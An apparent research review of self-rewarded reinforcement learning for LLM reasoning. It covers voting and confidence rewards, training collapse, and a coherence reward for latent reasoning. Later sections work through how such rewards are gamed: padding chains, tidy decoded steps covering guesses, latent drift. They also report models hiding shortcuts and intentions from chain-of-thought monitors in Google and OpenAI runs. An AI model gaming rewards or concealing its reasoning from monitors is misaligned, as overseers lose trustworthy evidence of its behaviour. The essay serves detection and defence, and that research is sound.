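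Consistency and volatility separate right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, average consistency was 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On MATH-500, average volatility was 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones. But these averages mix easy and hard questions. Zheng and Lee avoided this problem when testing ATP-Latent's coherence score, because they compared samples for the same question.

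The steps may help more with stability than with accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' training curves, CoVo's reward remained a more reliable indicator of correct answers than rewards based on voting. CoVo also preserved more variety. On maths problems, the entropy of the reasoning tokens fell from 0.150 before training to 0.082 with CoVo, 0.065 with TTRL and 0.033 with GRPO.

### Rewarding confidence

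Two other methods reward a model for being sure of each word, without comparing steps or answers. Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform:

$$r = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \text{KL}\big(U \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big),$$

where *q* is the question and *o* is the response. With a four-word vocabulary, a uniform prediction scores 0. A prediction of 70% for one word and 10% for each of the others scores 0.43, and one of 97% and 1% scores 2.08.

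*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, which uses negative entropy, averaged over the response, as its reward. The same three predictions would get −1.39, −0.94 and −0.17, so the two rewards rank them in the same order.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model (one without instruction tuning), on 7,500 maths problems:

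| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer (GRPO) | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with voting matched training with the answer key on maths, and Intuitor came close. Intuitor did better on the last two sets, which test programming, although it trained only on maths. Some of these gains probably come from learning to write a usable response. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K with Intuitor. A model can't learn that much arithmetic from its own confidence, and Zhao and colleagues note that this model produced repetitive text before the training.

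RENT's results are for instruction-tuned models, which already follow the expected format fairly well. RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME exam. A reward for format alone reached 77.4% and 15.6%, so formatting explains only part of the gain. Random rewards reached the same scores as the format reward, so a small improvement is not evidence that a reward measures anything useful.

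Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. For GSM8K, they used separate training questions, and the same model improved only from 90.6% to 91.1%, slightly less than with the format reward.

### Early gains, then decline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, continued this kind of training for longer. They tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards, but not majority voting. With self-certainty, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B scored:

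| Training step | Base: MATH-500 | Base: GSM8K | Instruct: MATH-500 | Instruct: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 86.0 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 62.1 | 82.1 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 75.6 | 59.1 | 80.2 |
| 60 | 49.6 | 70.1 | 53.4 | 75.0 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 67.0 | 49.6 | 74.5 |

The base model improved for 20 steps and then declined, ending below its starting point on MATH-500. The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start on both tests. With the entropy rewards, the base model's training broke down completely within 40 steps.

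The early gain came from better formatting. Before training, the base model gave 291 right answers on MATH-500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format and didn't count. After 20 steps it gave 289 right answers, all but one in the right format. By step 40, the number of right answers had fallen to 261, going by the paper's detailed counts.

*No Free Lunch* attributes the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps" tend to appear where a model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, so rewarding certainty discourages them. Their frequency in the base model's responses fell by more than half in 40 steps. The model then checked its work less and stuck with its first idea.

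This decline did not happen in every run. The MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math rose steadily from 53.2% to 67.0% when it was trained with self-certainty. That model had already had extensive maths training. With token-level entropy, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1% to 78.8%. *No Free Lunch* counts Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B as base models, but He and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B as the instruction-aligned version of a separate base model. It is therefore safer to compare the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B.

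The instruction-tuned results seem to conflict with those for RENT and CoVo. Differences in training data may partly explain this. The RENT experiments mostly trained on a few dozen to a few hundred test questions, while *No Free Lunch* used 7,500 questions separate from the test set. The type of reward also seems to matter. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with CoVo, majority voting improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 4.2 points on MATH-500, whereas self-certainty made the same model worse in *No Free Lunch*.

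### How long before collapse?

In the most systematic study of this question, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems. With rewards based on majority voting, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of training with labels, but later it fell while the reward kept rising. Even when they combined the most stable settings they had found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

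Of the five rewards, majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

The results also depend on the starting model. By step 200, Qwen2.5-1.5B's voting reward almost never matched the true answers, but the reward stayed more than 80% accurate throughout training for a version of the model fine-tuned on reasoning examples. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before failing also gained more from ordinary training with labels.

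In training runs of 600 steps each, He and colleagues compared sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the model raised its reward in ways that lowered its accuracy. They suggest that a model trained on a few problems memorises answers to them without changing much else.

One training run used 32 problems chosen so that nearly every majority answer was wrong. Accuracy on two competition test sets still improved, so a better test score does not prove that the majority answers were right.

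Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. In a simplified model, each of *N* problems has two possible answers. The log-odds of the first answer to problem *i* are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem and *v* is shared by all of them. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

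where *p* is the probability of the first answer. This is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. With learning rate η, the log-odds change as

$$\dot{z}_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term makes each problem's own majority answer more likely. It shrinks as *N* grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term moves every problem towards the same answer and doesn't shrink.

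With many problems, a small random imbalance in the shared term can grow before the individual answers settle. Eventually the model gives the same answer to every problem and earns full reward. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of about 0.62 for each preferred answer, this collapse occurred above about 536 problems. If the model started with a probability above about 0.79 for every preferred answer, it never collapsed.

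Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding the direction back caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory was much less reliable at predicting collapse. Predictions based on each network's state after brief training with labels, before reinforcement learning, were right in 71% of cases, and one network with almost no predicted risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from always giving the same one, but accuracy still fell to chance, so varied answers don't guarantee that training is still working.

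### Correcting the vote

Co-rewarding is meant to make shared mistakes less likely to be rewarded. The model answers both the original question and a reworded version. In He and colleagues' formula, a response gets one point if it matches the most common answer to the original and another if it matches the most common answer to the reworded version. If the model leaves out breakfast only because the original mentions it in passing, a clearer wording might make 18 the most common answer to the reworded version. The answers 18 and 24 would then earn one point each, whereas TTRL would reward only 24. If 24 is still the most common answer after the rewording, it gets both points.

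He and colleagues did not include Co-rewarding among the five rewards they trained with, so their study doesn't show whether it prevents collapse or only delays it. Co-rewarding also depends on rewordings that keep the question's meaning, since otherwise the two votes are about different problems.

Another approach uses some labels to find wrong votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested an idealised version that checks every vote against the true answer and nearly eliminates the influence of incorrect samples. For most models, this worked about as well as ordinary training with labels, which suggests that wrong votes cause much of the damage. But with one model, both this method and ordinary GRPO tended to collapse without a KL penalty, so correct labels don't guarantee stability.

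### Applying this to latent steps

All of these experiments used written reasoning or, in Ding's case, simple classification, so their results may not carry over to latent reasoning. Like most of these methods, ATP-Latent's coherence-only version improves early, within 800 steps. It also trains on about 77,000 questions, far more than the 512 at which majority voting failed. But we can't predict when ATP-Latent would collapse from either number, because its reward works differently.

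A vote creates a feedback loop, since a more common answer earns more reward and becomes even more common. ATP-Latent's score doesn't depend on how common an answer is, so a coherent chain ending in 26 earns the full score whether it appears once or ten times in a group. This removes one cause of collapse, but Ding's argument about shared parameters may still apply. If a habit raised the coherence score on every problem, training on each problem would reinforce it, whether or not it improved the reasoning.

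Rewards based on a model's confidence become less informative as training makes the model more confident. He et al. argue that outside checks, such as running a program or testing a proof, avoid this problem. Verifying an equation such as "16 − 3 = 13" is also an outside check, and it stays equally strict throughout training. ATP-Latent's weak point is its decoder, because correctly checking the decoded equation is of little use if that equation no longer matches the latents.

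CoVo could score latent reasoning without a decoder by measuring the model's probability of each candidate answer after every latent token, as it does after every written step. But a latent model's answer can change along the way even when its final answer is right. In the earlier example about pails of water, the model's answer after zero to six latent tokens was 85, 85, 55, 165, 55, 55 and 55. If 85 and 165 were among the candidates, this correct chain would have a consistency of only 0.5 and a volatility of 0.5.

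CoVo would also give near-perfect scores to latents that have no effect on the answer. On the logic puzzles where deleting Coconut's latents hardly changed its accuracy, the model's final answer is probably already the most likely one before the first latent. CoVo would therefore need the same deletion and editing tests as a score based on decoded steps.

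## How the reward is gamed and how to catch it

A model games a reward when it raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. This can happen without intent, because if some samples score well for a bad reason, GRPO makes samples like them more common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to reducing many qualities to one number, which means very different behaviours can get the same score.

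An extreme example from the egg problem is the chain "16 + 2 = 18", which is nonsense because it adds eggs to dollars. It passes the arithmetic, source and matching checks because the equation is true, both inputs appear in the question, and the result matches the answer. It therefore gets full marks, as the clean solution does.

Zheng and Lee don't report any gaming by ATP-Latent, so the exploits in the next two parts come from analyzing the score's formula and the frozen decoder. Gating the bonus on correctness prevents none of these exploits, because a sample can use any of them and still give the right answer.

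### Padding and shortening

Suppose a model solves the egg problem with "3 + 4 = 7; 16 − 3 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18". Nothing uses the 7, so two of the three steps pass and the score is 0.67. If the model then adds "18 + 0 = 18" three times before it answers 18, every added step passes and the score rises to 5/6, or 0.83. In general, adding *k* passing steps to a chain in which *m* of *n* steps pass gives

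$$\frac{m+k}{n+k},$$

which gets closer to 1 as *k* grows. ATP-Latent allows ten steps, so padding could take this chain to 9/10 without fixing anything.

An arithmetic check doesn't catch the padding, because 18 + 0 is 18. The source check rejects it because 0 doesn't appear in the question, but the model could pass all three checks by repeating "9 × 2 = 18" instead.

Padding is probably harder for ATP-Latent than for a model that reasons in words. The model has to continue past the point where the stop head learned to end the reasoning, and the extra latents have to decode to equations instead of empty strings. Reinforcement learning could still teach it to pad if a few samples happened to run past that point and got a higher reward.

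Cutting steps can also raise the score. If the model drops the first two steps and keeps only "9 × 2 = 18", it scores 1/1 instead of 2/3. Chen, Leong and colleagues found that decoding errors grow along the chain, so long chains will tend to score lower than short ones even when the reasoning is just as good. If every step were equally likely to pass, the expected score would be the same at any length. If every latent decodes to an empty string, the score is 0/0, which the program should treat as zero.

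The token counts show little sign of padding or shortening. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning with the full reward raised the average from 9.5 tokens to 9.8, and training on coherence without correctness lowered it to 9.4. A step takes two latent tokens, so both changes are less than a fifth of a step. When Zheng and Lee raised the limit from ten steps to twenty after training, the average rose only to 9.9. However, padding on some questions could offset shortening on others and leave the average nearly unchanged.

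### Tidy steps and unfamiliar latents

A model might get 18 directly from the question and also produce latents that decode to the clean solution. Zheng and Lee expect the coherence reward to discourage such shortcuts, since latents that play no part in the answer may decode to inconsistent steps. That is reasonable, but the model can respond either by starting to use its latents or by keeping the shortcut and making the latents decode to tidier steps. Neither the coherence score nor accuracy would distinguish these cases, so catching the shortcut requires the swapping and editing tests described earlier.

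The reward could also worsen the latents' drift away from the frozen decoder's training data. If latents in some region outside that data happen to decode to matching equations, the reward will pull the latents towards that region, and ATP-Latent has no KL penalty to limit the drift.

The correctness reward gives some protection, because latents that drift too far should start to cause wrong answers. But this works only if the answer depends on the latents. Otherwise they can drift without reducing accuracy, so these two exploits make each other easier.

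### Drift in a video model

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift in a model that generates videos. The model starts from random noise and gradually refines a set of latents, which a decoder turns into frames. Decoding is slow, so a reward model scores the unfinished latents directly. Su and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of videos in which one was better than the other, then froze it and trained the video model to score higher.

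Without any safeguard, the score came close to its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15 and had collapsed by update 100. A run with an extra loss on real videos, meant to hold the model near its original training, went wrong more slowly:

| Training step | Reward | Videos with motion (%) | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
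| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

At step 500, the reward model gave generated latents an average score of 0.753, compared with 0.554 for latents from real videos. In another run with a fixed reward, real and generated latents had separated almost completely, with only 1.3% of a sample's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. The generated latents had moved outside the range of the real ones, into a region where the reward model gave high scores but had never learned to tell good videos from bad.

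Subject consistency measures whether a person or object looks the same from one frame to the next. The score rose while the videos got worse, because a video in which nothing moves is perfectly consistent. Similarly, a step such as "18 + 0 = 18" keeps a chain of equations consistent without advancing the solution.

Drift in ATP-Latent would probably take much longer than a few hundred updates. Su and colleagues attribute the speed of the failure in their setting to continuous latents, the lack of a decoder between the latents and the reward model, and a reward gradient that reaches the video model directly. ATP-Latent also has continuous latents, but they pass through a decoder and an equation checker before being scored, and GRPO uses only the resulting score, not its gradient. Drift might also be harder to notice, because a wrongly decoded equation lacks the visible flaws of a ruined video.

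CORE counters reward gaming by continually retraining the reward model on the video model's latest output, with about ten reward-model updates for each video-model update. Retraining alone did not work. Motion first increased, appearing in 84–90% of videos depending on the learning rate, and then fell to 17–19%. CORE adds two restrictions. It stops trying to raise a generated latent's score once it matches that of a real video for the same prompt, and it pulls the generated latents' features towards those of the real video. With both restrictions, the average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1 after 600 steps, though image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4.

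### What a consistency checker did to exam answers

The best evidence on gaming in written reasoning comes from *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice law exam questions with an outcome reward. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen answer, from 7% to 31%. By the end of training, 23% of the right answers and 42% of the wrong ones contradicted their reasoning.

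CLARITY adds a second model, the checker, which has no special legal or medical training. The checker reads the reasoning and lists the options the reasoning supports. CLARITY penalizes the response if this list doesn't match the final answer or if the checker can't find a clear verdict on the options.

Training has two stages. On the first 500 questions, a simple text-matching program rewards responses that discuss one option at a time, whether or not the answer is right. This makes the reasoning easy to check. On the remaining questions, Lin and colleagues drop that requirement, reward correct answers and switch on the checker. Separately, CLARITY takes apart the easier questions and recombines their options into harder ones. The table gives averages over law and medicine, in per cent:

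| Training | Consistent | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 39.4 | 35.5 |
| Outcome reward | 75.3 | 61.1 | 51.4 |
| Outcome reward, recombined questions | 82.2 | 61.1 | 55.1 |
| Two stages with the checker | 91.6 | 59.3 | 56.0 |
| Full CLARITY | 91.8 | 61.3 | 58.9 |

The full method raised consistency by 16.5 points over the outcome reward and left accuracy almost unchanged. The two stages and the checker alone produced nearly all of the consistency gain, but accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Adding the recombined questions recovered the lost accuracy. Consistency ended close to its level before training, so the checker mostly prevented the drop in consistency that the outcome reward would have caused.

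The version of CLARITY without recombined questions did worse than the outcome reward on open-ended questions too, where answers are scored by their overlap with a reference answer. It scored 23.6 in law and 18.3 in medicine, compared with 26.6 and 19.4 for the outcome reward. Full CLARITY scored 27.2 in law and 22.6 in medicine.

The detailed counts for the 2,114 law questions reveal a less obvious cost:

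| Response | Outcome reward | Full CLARITY |
|---|---|---|
| Right, consistent | 951 | 1,150 |
| Right, inconsistent | 285 | 42 |
| Wrong, consistent | 513 | 840 |
| Wrong, inconsistent | 365 | 82 |

CLARITY produced more correct answers with consistent reasoning, as intended, but also many more wrong answers with consistent reasoning. Under the outcome reward, 65.0% of consistent answers were correct, compared with 58.5% of all answers, so consistency was a modest sign of a correct answer. Under CLARITY, the figures were 57.8% and 56.4%, so it was almost no sign at all. I wouldn't call this gaming, since the reasoning may really have become more consistent, but contradictions became much less useful for spotting wrong answers.

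### Weak checkers and vague answers

Lin and colleagues also tested how good a checker has to be. They took the inconsistencies that DeepSeek-V3 found and checked whether much smaller Qwen models also caught them. The 0.5-billion-parameter model caught 21%, the 1.5-billion model caught 40%, and the 7-billion model caught 94%.

If 30 of a model's 100 responses are inconsistent, the 1.5-billion-parameter checker catches 12 of them and misses 18. Training then favours the kinds of inconsistency the checker misses. When Lin and colleagues used this checker in training, the reasoning became simpler and more superficial, and a judge model rated its quality lower.

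The 7-billion-parameter checker wasn't enough by itself either. Without the first training stage, responses became much shorter, and more of them discussed the options as a whole instead of one by one, even when the question needed a detailed analysis. Lin and colleagues interpret this as gaming. A careful discussion of four options has four places where the checker could flag a mismatch, while a vague paragraph that ends in a clear verdict has none. The same incentive could cut an egg solution down to one equation.

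With the first stage included, the share of vague responses fell, rose again once the requirement ended, and then levelled off. Lawyers and doctors, rather than another model, rated 50 sampled responses in each field on a five-point scale. Average ratings rose slightly, from 3.3 under the outcome reward to 3.5 under CLARITY for correctness and professionalism, and from 3.1 to 3.2 for readability.

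A 7-billion-parameter model was much less useful as a judge of the reasoning itself. When Lin and colleagues asked it to reward only responses without errors, average accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 61.1% for the outcome reward. A small model can compare a conclusion with an answer because this takes much less knowledge than judging a legal argument.

### A penalty that Google applied by accident

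A coherence reward puts pressure on a model's reasoning, and a penalty can do the same. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

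Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

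If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start. In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without access to the reasoning, these words stayed about as frequent throughout. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence is one small run and one comparison.

Like this penalty, a coherence reward scores the reasoning, so a model can earn more by changing its reasoning without changing its behaviour. The penalty lowered the reward for mentioning a shortcut, which a model could easily avoid by saying nothing. A coherence reward doesn't penalize any particular content, and an empty chain earns no bonus if the program handles it properly. The greater danger is therefore that a model writes a tidy chain to cover a guess, rather than that it leaves something out.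 In both cases, training removes the evidence that would have revealed the shortcut.

In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, rewarding models according to a monitor of their written reasoning helped when optimisation was light, but when it was too strong, the models hid their intentions and kept cheating. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier evidence as inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor, so concealment isn't inevitable.

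### What to monitor

The reward rises whether a model is improving or gaming, so its curve is no use as a warning. These measurements are more informative if one takes them before reinforcement learning and again every few hundred updates:

1. Compare the coherence score with accuracy on held-out questions. The warning sign is a score that keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off or started to fall. It also helps to repeat Zheng and Lee's comparison of coherence in correct and incorrect samples. If the gap between them shrinks, the score is losing its connection with correctness.

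2. Count the decoded steps for each question and compare them with the supervised model's count for the same question. A rise suggests padding, particularly if results repeat. A fall suggests shortening.

3. Track length separately from the number of steps. In written reasoning, the warning sign is the one in CLARITY, where responses became short and general. In latent reasoning, watch for a growing number of latents that decode to empty strings, because the model may be doing work there that the score can't see.

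4. Measure diversity by decoding many attempts at each problem and recording how often each next step occurs, as Zheng and Lee did. If one branch takes over, exploration is dying out. If the same closing steps turn up on unrelated problems, the model has probably found a template that scores well.

5. Score a sample with a second checker that plays no part in training. For written reasoning this can be a stronger judge model. For latents, one can train another decoder on the same data from a different random start. The two decoders should mostly agree on familiar latents, and growing disagreement suggests that the latents have drifted.

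6. Have people label a small random sample of correct answers with high coherence scores, without showing them the scores. They should mark whether each step makes sense for the question, which would catch "16 + 2 = 18" at once.

The swapping and editing tests belong on the same schedule, since nothing in this list shows whether the answer depends on the latents.

A small human audit can rule out widespread gaming. If reviewers find no flawed chain among 100, the true rate is probably below 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% flawed to 20%, however, reviewers would need to label about 200 chains before training and 200 after.

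A more direct test for drift, borrowed from the video study, is to pool equal numbers of latents from before and after reinforcement learning and find the nearest neighbours of each. If the two sets overlap completely, about half of the neighbours should come from the other set. A figure near the 1.3% in CORE would mean that the decoder is reading vectors unlike any in its training data. A moderate fall below half is harder to interpret, because the model may just be finding new solutions.

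### Matching countermeasures to exploits

| Exploit | Countermeasure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Ignore steps whose result an earlier step already gave | Some real steps no longer count |
| Shortening | Pay no bonus below a minimum number of steps | Penalises solutions that are rightly short |
| Nonsense that matches | Have a judge model read the question and the steps | Costs compute, and the judge can be fooled |
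| Vague wording | Teach explicit steps first, then use a capable checker | May impose a rigid style |
| Steps that the answer doesn't use | Stop training when edits no longer change the answer as expected | Detects the problem but doesn't prevent it |
| Unfamiliar latents | Add a KL penalty or continue some supervised training | Leaves less room for new solutions |

Ignoring repeated results would lower the padded egg chain's score from 0.83 back to 0.67. Another option is to subtract a fixed amount for each step that fails, instead of rewarding the share that pass. The penalty for the unused 7 would then be the same however much padding followed it. But this increases the incentive to shorten chains, since a chain with one step can fail at most once, so this method also needs a minimum length. The minimum could come from the supervised model's correct samples for the same question. A single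 minimum for all questions would encourage the model to pad the easy ones.

Capping the score is less useful for ATP-Latent than for other systems. GRPO-CARE caps likelihood and CORE compares against a real video, so both stop rewarding improvements beyond a certain point. The natural cap for ATP-Latent would be the coherence of the written solution to the same question, but clean written solutions will usually score 1 already, and a cap of 1 would change nothing.

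The simplest way to counter drift is to mix some supervised training into the reinforcement learning stage. The model would work on problems from the supervised stage, and the frozen decoder would try to recover the written steps from the model's latents. The decoder's error would update only the reasoning model. This keeps the latents readable and needs no new labels, because the written solutions already exist. But it also pulls the model back towards a single written solution per problem, a tendency Zheng and Lee wanted reinforcement learning to remove, so the supervised training should have a small weight.

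Retraining the scorer, as CORE does, is harder with latents because Su and colleagues had real videos to train against, and no known correct text exists for a latent the model has just produced.

Whatever other safeguards are used, the stopping point and the checkpoint to keep should be chosen by held-out accuracy. This matters most when coherence replaces the correctness reward, because nothing else in that set-up would reveal a fall in accuracy. The check needs only a modest number of labelled answers. With 500 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to confirm a gain as small as the 0.9 points that ATP-Latent got from coherence alone.
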